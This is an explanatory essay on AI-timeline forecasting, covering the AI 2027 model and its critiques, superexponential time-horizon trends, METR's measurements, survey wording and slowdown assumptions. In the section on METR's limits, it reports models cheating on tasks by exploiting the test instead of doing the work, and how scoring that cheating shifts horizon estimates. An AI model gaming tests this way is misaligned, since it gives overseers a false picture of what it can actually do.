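In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. By this rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it makes the date depend heavily on the present doubling time, which forecasters have to estimate from a trend that recently changed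 speed.

Both sides agree that the data are weak evidence for a superexponential trend. Lifland relies more on two arguments. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The other is that years-long projects all require planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long projects at once. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge.

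titotal doubts that this applies to language models, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long tasks than of short ones. The disagreement is therefore partly about data. If developers can build enough training environments with long tasks, or if skills learned on shorter tasks carry over, Lifland's argument is plausible. If each step up in length needs its own large supply of tasks, doublings could get harder.

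Someone who accepts the argument still has to choose a value for *d*. Without looking at what his answers implied for the model, Lifland estimated how much harder it is for an AI to go from one-hour to four-hour tasks than from one-week to four-week tasks. His answer implied a *d* of about 0.93. A similar comparison of going from one to four weeks with going from one to four years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after six and a half years when *d* is 0.93 and after a year and a half when it is 0.7. He chose 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past data poorly, and he considers the choice very uncertain.

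A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A software engineer might do about ten years of uninterrupted programming in a career, so an AI that can reliably do longer tasks exceeds any one person. The reader thought even one month at 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo called it reasonable to combine a plain exponential with a lower requirement. By the calculation above, a one-month requirement with *d* = 1 takes about 41 months, the same as a one-year requirement with *d* = 0.92, so two forecasters can disagree about both numbers and publish the same date.

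Other researchers think the upturn has already started. In a post about easily checked programming tasks, Redwood Research says progress in 50% horizons is well into its superexponential phase. But a temporary boost from reinforcement learning (RL) would look much the same over a short period.

Some of titotal's criticisms concerned plain mistakes. The model implied that AI's help made AI research progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug, and fixing it delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. These shifts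 came almost entirely from people reading the code and the reasoning behind it. The forecasters argue that the model was still better than intuition alone and that publishing it allowed others to find the mistakes.

Kwa's simpler model is less sensitive to its parameters. Its median moves only from 2032 to 2034 if research gets harder almost as fast as he considers possible. It gives a date after 2036 only if difficulty grows unusually fast and automation is unusually slow. He concludes in his note for METR that any reasonable model will give a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend their resources. His model gives no probability for this, so forecasters have to estimate it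 themselves.

### A fast case and a slow case

Suppose a forecaster thinks current trends will either continue or break. If they continue, the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031. If they break, it is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2031 to the start of 2051. Let *w* be the probability of the fast case. The median is then:

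2027 + 4 × 0.5/*w*, if *w* is at least one half

2031 + 20 × (0.5 − *w*)/(1 − *w*), if *w* is less than one half

| Probability of the fast case | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2027.7 | 2030.3 | 2046.0 |
| 50% | 2027.8 | 2031.0 | 2047.0 |
| 40% | 2028.0 | 2034.3 | 2047.7 |
| 30% | 2028.3 | 2036.7 | 2048.1 |

In this example, reducing the probability of the fast case from 60% to 30% moves the median, which is the number forecasters usually publish, by more than six years, even though the date range of each case stays the same. The 10th percentile moves by only eight months and the 90th by about two years.

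The median moves so far because the slow case spreads its probability over many more years than the fast case. With 60% on the fast case, the median falls before 2031, where each year holds 15% of the probability and one percentage point spans 24 days. Lowering that weight to 40% moves the median past 2031, where each year holds only 3% and one percentage point spans four months.

Real distributions have no sharp edge in 2031, so they are usually less extreme. In August 2026 Halstead gave the AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 60% chance by January 2030. Around his median, one percentage point therefore corresponds to about five weeks, and a change of 20 points could move the median by roughly two years.

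Evidence about data or RL often changes the probabilities of the two cases but not their dates. In the fast case, developers keep finding ways to use text more efficiently, build enough training environments and make up for any lost gains from RL. In the slow case, at least one of these efforts fails. The two cases look nearly the same until that failure, so a forecaster can learn little from steady benchmark progress about which one is happening.

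Even weak evidence can move the median by years when the median is near the boundary. Suppose a forecaster starts with 40% on the fast case, then sees a result that is twice as likely in the fast case as in the slow one. The probability of the fast case rises to 57%, and the median moves from 2034.3 to 2030.5. METR's finding of no clear data bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months is evidence of this kind. The finding is more likely if data will never be a serious constraint, but it is also compatible with a shortage that starts in 2028.

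Forecasters can reasonably disagree about how much the same result should count. Two forecasters might both start by giving the fast case a 40% probability. If one judges the result twice as likely in the fast case as otherwise, and the other judges it only 1.2 times as likely, their medians end up at 2030.5 and 2033.0 respectively.

### The limits of METR's measurements

Measurement errors affect a forecast date directly, by changing the starting point, and indirectly, by making one case look more likely. METR's March 2026 correction lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or about one month of progress if horizons double every 89 days and two months if they double every 196 days.

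The way METR scores cheating has a much larger effect. A model cheats when it passes a task by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted such attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours.

| Starting horizon | Time to 2,000 hours at 89 days per doubling | At 196 days per doubling |
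|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 22 months | 48 months |
| 71 hours | 14 months | 31 months |
| 270 hours | 8 months | 19 months |

How METR scores cheating can therefore matter about as much as the choice between its fastest and slowest trends. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating. But if METR counts it as success, the model gets credit for work it hasn't done, and a company couldn't use that model to replace its engineers.

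METR's results also depend on the software that gives a model its tools and manages its working memory. A reader told the AI Futures Project that METR's version of this software was basic, so models might do longer tasks with better tools. The project replied that METR had since tested alternatives, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and was more confident that its own setup brought out what the models could do. The project still thought a slightly lower requirement for an AC would be reasonable.

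Release dates can also distort the slope. According to a rumour that the *AI 2027* forecasters mentioned, OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after pretraining it, while xAI released Grok 3 after one month. The releases were 23 months apart, so the models would have finished pretraining 29 months apart. Progress measured by release date would then look about 26% faster than it was. The forecasters had cited the shrinking delay as a reason to expect superexponential growth, but titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay implies slower growth, and they agreed to remove the argument. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers also improve models between pretraining and release.

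In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes how quickly one result can change a forecast. The older trend, extended from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after making her forecasts for the year, she already felt they were much too conservative. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to show on its own that the trend had changed.

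Measurement may get worse just when it would be most useful. Longer tasks cost METR much more to build and to time with human experts. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027. Forecasters then couldn't tell steady exponential growth from growth that is about to become infinite, and *d* would still be a guess.

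### What the question asks

Survey results depend heavily on the wording of the question. The AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (machines better than people at every task) but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that the second question also requires the economy to adopt the technology. That may explain part of the 69-year gap, but adoption would have to be extraordinarily slow to explain all of it.

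Since the previous survey, the median had moved 13 years earlier for machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for the automation of labour. Asking about the same milestone in a different way, such as asking for a probability instead of a year, can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is about as far as the median for machine intelligence moved between the two surveys.

The surveys still provide some information, since both medians moved to earlier dates. But it would be a mistake to compare medians from surveys that used different questions.

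Definitions matter inside forecasting models too. The AI Futures Project defines a task's length by how long people take to do it, so an AI could have an infinite horizon by matching people on tasks of every length. Others think of length as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps. There would then always be a harder task, so every horizon would be finite and the main argument for a *d* below 1 would no longer apply. The project also counts a success only if the AI works as fast as a typical human colleague and uses no more than its share of the company's compute. METR sets no such limits, so an AI's horizon could in principle be longer on METR's chart than in the forecasting model.

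### What the forecast assumes

Many published medians, including the AI Futures Project's, are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. Kwa's date is conditional on compute and algorithms continuing to improve at roughly their expected rates. Such a forecast helps readers judge how fast the technology could develop, but its median isn't the date by which the milestone has an even chance of actually arriving.

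In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its RL training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. A two-week pause has almost no effect on a date several years away. The pauses matter more as evidence that companies will sometimes stop, which makes a longer slowdown somewhat easier to imagine, though they don't show that competitors would stop as well.

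A modest chance of a long slowdown can move the median by more than a year. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast case a 60% probability, assuming no deliberate slowdown. If there is a 20% chance that governments or companies would turn the fast case into the slow one, the probability of the fast case falls to 48%. The median then moves from 2030.3 to 2031.8, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

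The forecast can affect this probability. A widely believed early date could lead governments to intervene or companies to race. Forecasters who include such reactions have to predict politics as well as technology, which is a good reason to publish the two judgements separately.

### Reporting more than a median

A forecaster with the mixed distribution above could publish a 10% chance of arrival by September 2027, a 50% chance by spring 2030 and a 90% chance by the start of 2046. The forecaster would add that they gave the fast case a 60% probability and assumed no deliberate slowdown, and that a one-in-five chance of a slowdown would move the median to autumn 2031. A reader who gives the fast case only a 40% probability can then work out a median of 2034.3 without rejecting the rest of the forecast.

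Probabilities for particular years are often more useful than a median. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, who needs to know how likely AI is to make the degree worthless before it pays off. For a three-year degree starting in January 2027, the chance that the milestone arrives before graduation is 45% if the fast case has a 60% probability and 22.5% if it has a 30% probability. Either chance might be high enough to affect the decision, although the medians are more than six years apart.

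titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project agrees. But Lifland points out that extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or giving some weight to company leaders who expect AGI within a few years. These lead to very different plans, so avoiding numbers doesn't avoid the judgement.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different levels of investment or different policies, since a government can't learn from a single date whether its actions would make a difference. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should lead to a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. A forecaster can go further and state how much each event would change the probability of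 the fast case. Readers could then check whether a later revision followed from the evidence or from a new judgement.
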